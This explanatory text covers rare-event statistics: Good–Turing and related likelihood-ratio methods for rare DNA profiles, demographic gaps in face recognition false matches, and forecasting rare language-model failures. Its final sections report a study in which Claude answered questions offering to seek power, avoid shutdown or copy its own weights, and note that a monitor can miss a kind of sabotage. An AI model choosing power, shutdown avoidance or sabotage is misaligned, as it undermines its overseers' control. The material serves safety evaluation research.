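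Most of the solutions start from an idea that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Let n be the number of profiles in the database and n1 the number that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next man has a profile not yet in the database is

n1 / n

A man whose profile appears only once in the database would have counted as new had he been added last, because nobody else there shares it. If n1 of the n men have such a profile, the share who would have been new is n1/n. If all the men, including the next one to be added, are independent draws from the same population, this share estimates the chance that the next man's profile will be new.

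If 2,500 of the 10,000 profiles in a database appear only once, an estimated 25% of men have a profile that is not in the database, even though each of those missing profiles is extremely rare. But the court needs the frequency of one particular profile, and the 25% could be spread over a few thousand missing profiles or many millions.

### One match, four likelihood ratios

The simplest solution, the augmented count, adds the crime-scene profile to the database of n profiles. The profile then appears once among n + 1, so the LR is n + 1. A Bayesian version starts from a prior in which every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, then updates it with the database and the crime-scene profile. Its LR is about half as large, because the prior gives a lot of weight to unrealistically high frequencies.

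The generalised Good method also uses n2, the number of profiles that appear exactly twice. It uses only the facts that the profile is new to the database and that the suspect and the stain share it, and ignores what the profile looks like. If the suspect is the source, the probability of these two facts is just the probability that the profile is new, which is n1/n, or 0.25 here. If he isn't, two different men must share a profile that the database lacks. Removing two men who match each other and nobody else from the database would create the same situation, so the estimate is the fraction of all pairs that match in this way, or n2 divided by n(n − 1)/2. With n2 = 600, this is about 0.000012. Dividing 0.25 by 0.000012 gives 20,833, which is about how many times more probable the two facts are if the suspect is the source than if he isn't.

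Brenner's kappa method estimates the chance that a random man matches the stain, after the stain's profile is added to the database. It multiplies three probabilities: that his profile is already in the database (about 75%), that it is one of those that appear once (about 25%), and that it is the stain's profile (1 in 2,501). The result is about 1 in 13,336.

| Method | Data used | Formula | LR when n = 10,000, n1 = 2,500, n2 = 600 |
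|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented count | n | n + 1 | 10,001 |
| Bayesian augmented count | n | (n + 3) / 2 | 5,002 |
| Generalised Good | n, n1, n2 | n × n1 / (2 × n2) | 20,833 |
| Brenner's kappa | n, n1 | (n + 1)² / (n − n1) | 13,336 |

The choice of method alone changes the LR fourfold. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the lowest LR gives a 33% probability that the suspect is the source, and the highest gives 68%.

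Official bodies also recommend different methods, which give different LRs for the same match and database. Andersen and Balding found that a Polish-speaking working group recommended kappa, which gives 13,336 here, while the UK regulator favoured adding two copies of the profile to the database, which gives 5,001. Guidelines for the United States and Canada allow a 95% upper limit on the frequency, which gives about 3,300 before any further correction. This limit is the same 3/n bound that applies to an AI failure nobody has observed.

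Two of these formulas can also bring back the original problem of an infinite LR. The generalised Good LR is infinite if no profile appears exactly twice, and the kappa LR is infinite if every profile appears only once. In databases of the newest profiles, almost every profile appears only once.

A better formula can't remove the difficulty entirely. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) proves that no estimate of the total probability of unseen types is accurate, in percentage terms, for every possible population. The same holds for the chance of drawing one unseen type twice. Suppose a database has 1,000 profiles and no repeats. A population with 10 million equally common profiles would produce such a database 95% of the time, and one with a billion would almost always do so. The correct LR would be 10 million in the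 first case and a billion in the second. The expert can't tell from the database which is right, so they have to assume something about the rare profiles. Favaro and Naulet show that estimates of the Good–Turing kind are as good as any if the frequencies of rare types decline in a sufficiently regular pattern, but an expert can hardly confirm that pattern from a database with few repeats.

### Models of the unseen profiles

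The Poisson–Dirichlet method explicitly assumes that there are infinitely many possible profiles and that their frequencies, ranked from most to least common, follow a distribution with two adjustable parameters. The expert fits these parameters to how many profiles appear in the database once, twice, three times and so on. The expert can use the best-fitting pair or average over all plausible pairs, the same choice as between plug-in and Bayesian LRs in voice comparison.

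The methods so far ignore the marker values, so a profile one repeat away from a very common one gets the same LR as a profile unlike any other. Allele-frequency models use these values (an allele is the version of a marker that a man carries, here its number of repeats). The best known, the discrete Laplace model, assumes that the repeat counts at each marker cluster around a central value and become rarer by a constant factor with each step away from it. This is roughly what happens when mutations add or remove one repeat at a time. The model multiplies the probabilities across markers, and an extended version does this separately within several subpopulations. The graphical model instead lets each marker depend on one other marker.

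Using the extra detail can cause large errors when the database is small. Cereda (2015), in *Impact of model choice on LR assessment in case of rare haplotype match*, treated about 19,000 real profiles as a complete population, so that the true frequencies were known, and drew databases of 100 seven-marker profiles from it. The discrete Laplace model typically overstated the LR by a factor of about 6, and in the worst case by a factor of about 30,000. The middle half of the generalised Good estimates ran from about 20% below their target to about 38% above it, and none was wrong by more than a factor of 8. However, Cereda had to leave out of the generalised Good results the 121 databases in 100,000 that contained no profile seen exactly twice.

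However, the two methods estimated different quantities. The correct likelihood ratio was about 600 for the bare fact of a match on a new profile, and typically about 1,900 for the particular profile. The generalised Good method therefore makes the evidence roughly a third as strong, but the expert can estimate its figure much more reliably. For this reason Cereda prefers to speak of "a" likelihood ratio instead of "the" likelihood ratio. The trade-off seems clearly worthwhile with a database of 100 profiles, but may not be with one of 100,000.

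### Nine methods on simulated populations

In *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods*, Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026) made a much broader comparison of nine methods: the four in the table, the Poisson–Dirichlet method fitted in two ways, and three allele-frequency models. Real cases make poor tests because the true source often remains uncertain even after a verdict, so they simulated nine populations over 250 generations. The populations had from about 15,000 to 1.5 million living men and differed in how much the number of sons varied from man to man.

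They drew many cases from each population, always with a crime-scene profile that the database lacked. The suspect had that profile in same-source cases, while in different-source cases he was a random man, who usually didn't match. They scored each method by Cllr and split the score into discrimination and calibration.

Over all the cases, the methods discriminated about equally well, because most different-source cases involved no match and every method gives an LR of zero when there is no match. Calibration differed a good deal, with the methods based on how often profiles repeat (generalised Good, kappa and Poisson–Dirichlet) doing best, followed by the augmented counts. The allele-frequency models were the worst calibrated and overstated the evidence.

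Cereda and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. An allele-frequency model gives some probability to every combination of marker values, including the great majority that no man carries. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, too little is left for the profiles that do exist. If half the probability went to non-existent profiles, the real ones would on average get half of what they should, and an LR based on a halved frequency would be twice the correct one.

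The ranking changes among cases with a match. The augmented counts give every match in a given database the same LR, so they can't separate genuine matches from coincidences, and the methods based on repeats separate them only weakly. The allele-frequency models tended to give coincidental matches lower LRs than genuine ones. A coincidence requires two men with the same profile, which is more likely when the profile is less rare, and these models can partly identify the less rare profiles. Cereda and colleagues consider them the most promising for further work. This seems reasonable, since recalibration can correct LRs that are too large but can't separate cases that a method gives the same LR.

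In the population that the paper examines most closely, with about 150,000 men, every method gave every coincidental match an LR above 100. The paper calls these results strongly misleading, which they would be for the man concerned, but they don't show that the methods are faulty. Two random men from that population shared a profile only about once in 1,600 pairs, so a match is strong evidence, and even a perfectly calibrated method gives a high LR to a few innocent people. The miscalibration is the amount by which the LR exceeds the correct value.

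The results may not carry over to the newest kits. The simulated profiles had ten markers with a combined mutation rate of about 2% per generation, compared with 13.5% for a 27-marker profile. The researchers also had to limit the number of subpopulations in one allele-frequency model when the population was large, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

### Unseen types in a catalogue of AI incidents

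The Good–Turing estimate requires only counts, so a developer could apply it to AI failures. The 3/n bound puts an upper limit on the rate of one failure that a tester already knows to look for, whereas Good–Turing estimates the combined share of all unrecorded types. If reviewers sorted a hypothetical catalogue of 200 incidents into types, and 30 of those types appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 30/200, or a 15% chance that the next incident will be of a type not in the catalogue.

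This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent draws from a stable source, and AI incidents violate both assumptions. One faulty model version, or one widely shared prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, can produce dozens of near-identical reports within a week. A new model can also fail in ways its predecessor could not, so a catalogue built on last year's models describes a source that has since changed.

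Repetition can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) analyses a "sticky" source, which usually repeats its last output and occasionally makes a fresh draw. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely types of incident, and each new incident has a 90% chance of repeating the previous type. A catalogue of 200 incidents would then contain about 21 types, and only about two of them would appear exactly once. Good–Turing would put the chance of an unseen type at about 1%, but the catalogue would be missing more than 99% of the types, and a fresh draw would almost certainly produce one of them.

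Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out a window of neighbouring items instead of just one. For each incident, the developer would check whether its type also appears outside the surrounding weeks. This works if the dependence fades in much less time than the catalogue covers. It doesn't help when a new model changes the types of failure that can occur, because the method still assumes one long-run distribution.

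The estimate also depends on how the developer defines a type. Dividing incidents into finer types produces more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate, just as adding markers creates more unique DNA profiles. The 15% also refers only to incidents that someone notices and records. If a monitor always misses a certain kind of sabotage, that kind will never enter a catalogue built from the monitor's flags, so counting the entries can't reveal it.

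### Whose profiles are missing

A DNA database likewise covers only the men someone has sampled. The main international collection is the Y Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database (YHRD), to which laboratories and universities submit profiles. In July 2021 it held 337,449 profiles, but only 97,087 had all 27 markers of a newer kit. By May 2023 the total was about 350,000. Some 53% came from Asia, 21% from Europe and 12% from North America. Only 0.8% came from Oceania and 3% from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

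An earlier collection of 19,630 profiles was even more uneven. *A global analysis of Y-chromosomal haplotype diversity for 23 STR loci* (Purps, Siegert and colleagues, 2014) included 11,968 men living in Europe and 445 living in Africa. Cereda's test with small databases used these profiles.

A database can also have many profiles from a country but none from some of its ethnic groups. *Genetic structure and forensic characteristics of Tibeto-Burman-speaking Ü-Tsang and Kham Tibetan Highlanders* (2019) counted 26,933 profiles of the 27-marker type from China in YHRD, but none from the two Tibetan groups it studied.

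The profiles within a group are also not a random sample. Cereda and Gill (2020), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to the Rare Type Match Problem*, point out that YHRD combines police and laboratory collections with different selection rules, and ask whether prisoners represent the population outside prison. Many collections exclude close relatives, which makes common profiles look rarer than they are. De Knijff (2022), in *On the Forensic Use of Y-Chromosome Polymorphisms*, knew of no published study that had checked whether database frequencies match those in the general population.

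These gaps can harm an innocent suspect from a poorly sampled group. Suppose 1 in 200 men in a small community has a particular DNA profile, but a national database of 10,000 includes nobody from that community. The four methods in the table could give LRs of 5,000 to 21,000, but if the true source is another man from the community, the correct LR is only 200.

American guidelines use a correction for shared ancestry to try to allow for such differences. It adds a small constant to the estimated frequency, which caps the LR. For one 23-marker kit, the suggested constant caps the LR at 50,000 for most groups and at about 3,300 when Native Americans are considered. Andersen and Balding note that the right constant depends on the case and on where the database came from, so the default values may be too high or too low.

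A suspect's male-line relatives may also share his profile. In *How convincing is a matching Y-chromosome profile?* (2017), Andersen and Balding describe men with matching profiles as members of extended male-line clans, many of which may be absent from databases. Two fourth cousins in the male line are separated by ten father-to-son steps. At a mutation rate of 13.5% per step, their 27-marker profiles match about 23% of the time. The LR comparing the suspect with such a cousin as the source of the DNA is therefore only about 4, however rare the profile is in the database. For the newer kits, Andersen and Balding recommend telling the court how many men are likely to match, typically fewer than ten, and how closely related to the suspect they probably are.

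A database must sample the right group, but even then it may not be informative. *Forensic characteristics and population construction of two major minorities from southwest China* (2021) aimed to fill a gap in YHRD and found 206 different 37-marker profiles among 206 Miao men from Guizhou province. If a suspect from that group had a new profile, the kappa and generalised Good methods would both give an infinite LR, because no profile in the sample repeats. The augmented count would give an LR of 207, and its Bayesian version about 105. An expert who instead used a national database of 10,000 men could report an LR of 10,001 from the augmented count, even if none of those men were Miao.

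## Face recognition errors across demographic groups and image conditions

A face recognition algorithm can make very few mistakes on average and still make many more for some groups than for others. The average mostly reflects the groups that supply most of the test photographs, so an expert who relies on that average can overstate the evidence against someone from a group with few photographs in the test, even when the test used millions in total.

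### One threshold, several false match rates

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two embeddings to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of different-person pairs that the system declares a match. The true match rate, or recall, is the share of same-person pairs that it declares a match.

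Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the institute's own test results, a system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. If the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, more of those pairs reach the threshold.

A small shift in scores can greatly change the false match rate because the threshold is far out in the tail. If different-person scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above their average gives a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000. Moving the curve up by 0.63 standard deviations raises the rate to 1 in 1,000. Same-person scores may shift upwards too, so a group can have more false matches and fewer misses at the same threshold.

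Suppose group A supplies 95% of the different-person comparisons in a test and has a false match rate of 0.0001. Group B supplies the other 5% and has a rate of 0.001. The pooled rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145. With a true match rate of 95% for both groups, the likelihood ratio (LR) of a match is 0.95 divided by the false match rate:

| | False match rate | LR of a match |
|---|---|---|
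| Group A | 0.0001 | 9,500 |
| Group B | 0.001 | 950 |
| Pooled | 0.000145 | about 6,550 |

The pooled likelihood ratio (LR) is about seven times too high for group B and about 30% too low for group A. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a court using the pooled LR would put the probability that a suspect from group B is the person in the image at 87%, when the correct figure is 49%. Group B also accounts for about a third of all false matches but only a twentieth of the comparisons.

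### NIST's 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is the best-known measurement of how face recognition errors differ between demographic groups. The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US police mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and photographs of travellers at the border. The mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute.

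False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the oldest adults and youngest children had more than middle-aged people.

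Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter, although Grother and colleagues tested finished algorithms and did not try to establish causes. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, also lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause.

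Misses followed a different pattern and depended on how the photographs were taken. In mugshots, taken with equipment standardised to work well across races, Black people had the lowest miss rates. In the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates. NIST explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras can therefore reduce the gap in misses, but they are much less effective at reducing false matches, which occur even between excellent photographs when two faces are alike.

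The 2019 study also criticised many academic studies for comparing groups' miss rates after setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise their false match rates. This hides the gap in false match rates, which is larger than the gap in miss rates, and misstates the miss rates of a real system that uses a single threshold for everyone.

### NIST's results in 2025 and 2026

Algorithms have become much more accurate since 2019, but most still have unequal false match rates across demographic groups. Grother (2026) gave figures for a March 2023 algorithm in *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk to computing researchers. At a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, and pairs of Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72. At a true match rate of 95%, the nominal rate would give a likelihood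 ratio (LR) of about 32,000, but the correct LR for the Nigerian women would be about 68.

NIST also tests searches, in which an algorithm compares one photograph with everyone in a database. In one result highlighted in NIST's guide, updated in December 2025, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced about 200 times as many false matches as searches for East European women. The figure for West African women was 19 times. In another result, no group had more than three times the rate of East European women. A few search algorithms showed no detectable gap in 2019, so large gaps are not inevitable.

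These multiples partly reflect how many women from each group were in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches come mainly from a person's own group, dividing by group size gives the gap for each comparison. This reduces the 200-fold gap for East Asian women to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap for West African women to about 50-fold.

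Grother uses invented figures to show how database size and false match rates combine. In the example, a database contains 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. People from the two groups never match each other. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, produces about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger, so the group that makes up a fifth of the database receives 96% of the errors.

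Reporting has also improved. NIST now publishes summary measures of inequality for each algorithm, including the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For groups A and B above, that is 0.001 / 0.000316, or about 3.2. An international standard from 2024 requires this measure. A buyer can use it to compare algorithms, but an expert in a court case still needs the error rate for the people and images involved.

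The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests caused by false matches in the United States as of March 2026. It also describes the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Federal regulators found more false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

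Police searches often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, even if the person is not in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that unequal false match rates then don't affect the number of candidates returned, and a human reviewer decides what happens next. If the case reaches court, someone must still assess how strong the resemblance is as evidence.

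### Calibration by image condition

The meaning of a score depends on image quality as well as demographic group. Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very low-resolution faces can get high scores against other people's faces, and that both kinds of error increase as a head turns away from the camera. A score that is strong evidence when both images are passport photographs may be weak evidence when one is a tiny face from a security camera.

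*Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* (2022) compared three ways of turning face recognition scores into likelihood ratios. "Naive" calibration converts all scores in the same way, while the other two methods take account of the images, one through a quality score based on typicality and the other through image features. The study used three public collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild, SC Face and ForenFace. Its benchmark was a set of proficiency tests from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, the kind laboratories use to check their examiners. Both alternatives outperformed naive calibration. A commercial system also outperformed open-source software, although, according to the study, open software is easier for a court to scrutinise.

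Combining several images of the same person can help even more. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that averages the embeddings of several images, in some versions giving clearer images more weight, and compares the average with a good reference photograph. Cllr fell from 0.249 to 0.012 in the best case for security-camera images, and from 0.083 to 0.003 for social media images.

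Cllr values this low depend on nearly perfect labels. The researchers found that many photographs in the two social media collections carried the wrong person's name, and used an automatic method to correct the labels. With 1,000 same-person pairs, a single mislabelled pair that received an LR of 1/1,000 would add 0.005 to Cllr, more than the reported value of 0.003. A Cllr for an entire collection also can't show whether the LRs are equally good for every group in it.

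The published version, *Improving the evidential value of low-quality face images* (Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues, 2024), also changed the scoring. Earlier face systems mostly measured similarity and ignored typicality. The new score accounts for both, and regularised logistic regression converts it into an LR. Accounting for typicality directly addresses part of the group problem, but only if the data used to judge typicality include enough people from the group.

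Comparisons with human examiners mostly do not measure calibration. Grother cites a 2018 test by P. J. Phillips and colleagues to support the view that algorithms now far outperform people at comparing unfamiliar faces. Human accuracy in that test varied widely, and four of the five groups tested included someone with a perfect score. But the test scored accuracy by AUROC, which does not measure calibration, so an examiner with a perfect score could still overstate every likelihood ratio.

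### Splitting, pooling and partial pooling

Calibrating on group B alone removes the bias against that group but leaves much less data. Suppose a test has 200,000 independent different-person comparisons, of which 10,000 come from group B. At a false match rate of 0.001, about 10 of the group B comparisons would be false matches. A count of 10 is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the LR for group B could be anywhere from about 520 to 2,000. This range is still far more useful than the pooled figure of 6,550.

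If each group is calibrated separately and group B has only 1,000 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be a false match. The estimated false match rate would then be zero and the likelihood ratio infinite. Dividing the data further, whether into finer groups or by image quality as well as group, makes this more likely. The result is the same overconfidence that affects voice comparison with few speakers.

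NIST has to choose how finely to divide demographic groups when it reports results. It combines several countries into each region to get larger samples, but doesn't merge the Asian regions into one group, because that would mix people who look too different. It has no data for finer divisions, such as Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people within Nigeria. In an iris recognition test where Black women made up about 2% of the data, NIST left other races out of its fairness measure because they appeared too rarely.

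Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates a group's rate as a weighted average of the group's own rate and the pooled rate:

estimate = n/(n + k) × group's own rate + k/(n + k) × pooled rate

Here n is the number of comparisons from the group, and k sets how much weight the estimate gives the pooled rate. When n equals k, the group's own rate and the pooled rate get equal weight. In standard models, k is the chance variation within a group divided by the real variation between groups, so it is small when the groups differ a lot.

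Suppose k is 10,000 and group B's own rate comes out at exactly 0.001:

| Comparisons from group B | Weight on its own rate | Estimated false match rate | LR of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.00022 | about 4,270 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.00057 | about 1,660 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.00092 | about 1,030 |

The correct LR is 950. With partial pooling, 1,000 comparisons with no false match would give an LR of about 7,200 instead of an infinite one. But with so few comparisons, partial pooling overstates the evidence against group B by a factor of 4.5 even when the group's own data give exactly the right rate. Across many groups, partial pooling usually reduces the average error. It does the most harm to groups that are both small and unusual, because their estimates rely most on a pool that doesn't resemble them.

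Choosing the pool more carefully reduces this drawback. An estimate for older Nigerian women could use data on women from neighbouring countries instead of on everyone in the database. Pooling is also safer for miss rates than for false match rates, because miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3 in 2019. The same trade-off arises when a developer calibrates a monitor for a rarely used language.

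Statisticians often do partial pooling with mixed-effects models, which describe each group or person by an average value plus an individual deviation. Grother and colleagues noted that these models handle unequal group sizes well, but did not use them in 2019 because there were so many algorithms and photographs. Grother shows a mixed-effects model of iris scans in which each eye has its own starting point and rate of change over time.

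Separate thresholds for each group would be difficult to use at a border gate, because the system would have to work out a traveller's group before checking their identity, and could get it wrong. Grother and colleagues discounted the related idea of a threshold for each user. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false matches in every group but increases misses. An expert in a court case has more freedom than a border system because they can choose reference photographs to suit the case.

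### Who belongs in the relevant population

Choosing those photographs means deciding who else could have been in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give young adult men from a specific region as an example of a relevant population. The choice can greatly change the LR. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs, because many random pairs are easy to tell apart, such as an old man and a young woman.

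The case for a narrow population is that the image usually rules out most people. If it clearly shows an older woman, young men are not realistic alternatives, and including them makes the algorithm look better at the task than it is. The case for a broader population is that narrowing it leaves few reference photographs and may require an expert to guess age or ethnicity from a blurred image.

Either population can give the right answer if the prior odds are based on the same population. Suppose a city has a million adults, any of whom could be the person in the image, and 10,000 of them fit that person's description. The false match rate is 0.001 within that group and practically zero for everyone else.

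| Population | Prior odds | False match rate | LR of a match | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the city | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 95,000 | 0.095 |
| People who fit the description | 1 to 10,000 | 0.001 | 950 | 0.095 |

Both rows give a probability of about 9% that a matching suspect is the person in the image. But if a court has already used the description to narrow the field to 10,000 people and then hears the LR of 95,000, it will count the description twice and arrive at 90%. An expert should therefore say which population the LR assumes. The narrow population is usually safer because courts tend to hear the description anyway.

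The expert should define that population from the image and the circumstances of the case, not from the suspect's appearance. If a blurred image gives no clue to ethnicity, comparing a Japanese suspect only with other Japanese people assumes, without any basis, that the person in the image was Japanese. That assumption would usually make the evidence look weaker than it is.

An expert could narrow the comparison further, to photographs of the suspect alone. In the 2014 thesis *Biometric Score Calibration for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ali compared LRs based on reference scores from one suspect with LRs based on scores from people in general. The two differed significantly for voices, faces and fingerprints. There are also often too few reference scores from a single suspect to compute a stable LR.

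## Forecasting failures that testing did not show

A forensic expert always has a trace to compare, such as a voice or a face, but an AI developer may have to decide whether to release a model before the failure it fears has ever happened. If 1.3 in every million uses produced the failure, a thousand tests would have about a 0.13% chance of showing it, but a billion uses would produce about 1,300 failures. After 1,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures per 1,000 uses, or 3 million in a billion uses.

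*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling needs impractically many queries to measure rates this small precisely. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than just whether the model failed.

### How close a query comes to causing a failure

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query a thousand times and then give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. A query with p = 0.0001 and one with p = 0.000000000001 will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is far more dangerous.

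Many queries that look safe have a small probability of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

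Ten thousand answers per query is too many for routine testing, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. For each topic, they wrote one exact harmful sentence and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to each successive word in it. This takes a single pass through the model and can give a very low probability, such as 0.000001, even if the model never produces the sentence. But it misses every other sentence that would reveal the same information.

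Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the model's parameters. It also relies on another model to recognise harmful answers, so the estimate leaves out any kind of harm that the second model misses.

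### From ten scores to a forecast

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues draw a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries, measure p for each, and convert it to a score using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is 0 when the behaviour is certain and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Taking the second logarithm gives a score with no upper or lower limit, and a higher score still means a higher p. Any score on an extended line therefore converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

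They then keep only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1-in-1,000 query, the second highest for the top 1-in-500 query, and the tenth for the top 1-in-100 query. An ordinary least-squares fit through these ten points gives a straight line:

score of the top 1-in-n query = A + B × log n

Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, which makes the line straight. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a similarly regular way as computing power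 grows. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it.

If the top 1-in-100 query has p = 0.000001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has p = 0.0001, then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight line means that −log p falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries (n) | −log p of the top 1-in-n query | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
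|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 74% |

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

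In this example, the average p over the whole fitted curve is about 1.3 in a million, the rate given at the start of this section. About nine-tenths of that average comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 queries would usually miss the failure. The overall risk can also be high when no single query is very dangerous. In a million queries, the worst one would probably fail only 6.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure is 74%.

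The third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries that cause the failure regularly, meaning that their p is above a chosen threshold. On the same line, about 1 query in 2.6 million would have p above 0.1, and about 1 in 2.4 billion would have p above 0.5.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful instructions for 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract the instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, so they could check each forecast. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

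The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its tail, so its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives the mean log error, the average gap between forecast and result in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Ten-point method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
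| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The paper also reports that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method's forecasts are therefore usually fairly good but occasionally very bad, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones are bad.

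Underestimating risk makes a model look safer than it is. The ten-point method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. It also improved more with larger test sets. Its mean error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3 as the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, while the baseline's barely moved from 2.4. With only 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.

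In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated p by sampling answers repeatedly and checking for a key term. The mean log error was only 0.17. But with 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero p they could record was 0.01, so the experiment could hardly have shown errors of several powers of ten.

The misaligned choices are closer to what an agent monitor looks for. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or move its own weights elsewhere. The low error for worst-query risk is partly due to easy cases in which some test prompts already produced the bad choice. When no test prompt had a probability p above 0.5 of producing it, the error was 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. A choice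 between two written options may also be a poor guide to what an agent does over hours of work.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. This seems too optimistic, because going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and in their experiments on choosing models to search for harmful queries, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

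### Ten points and one fitted line

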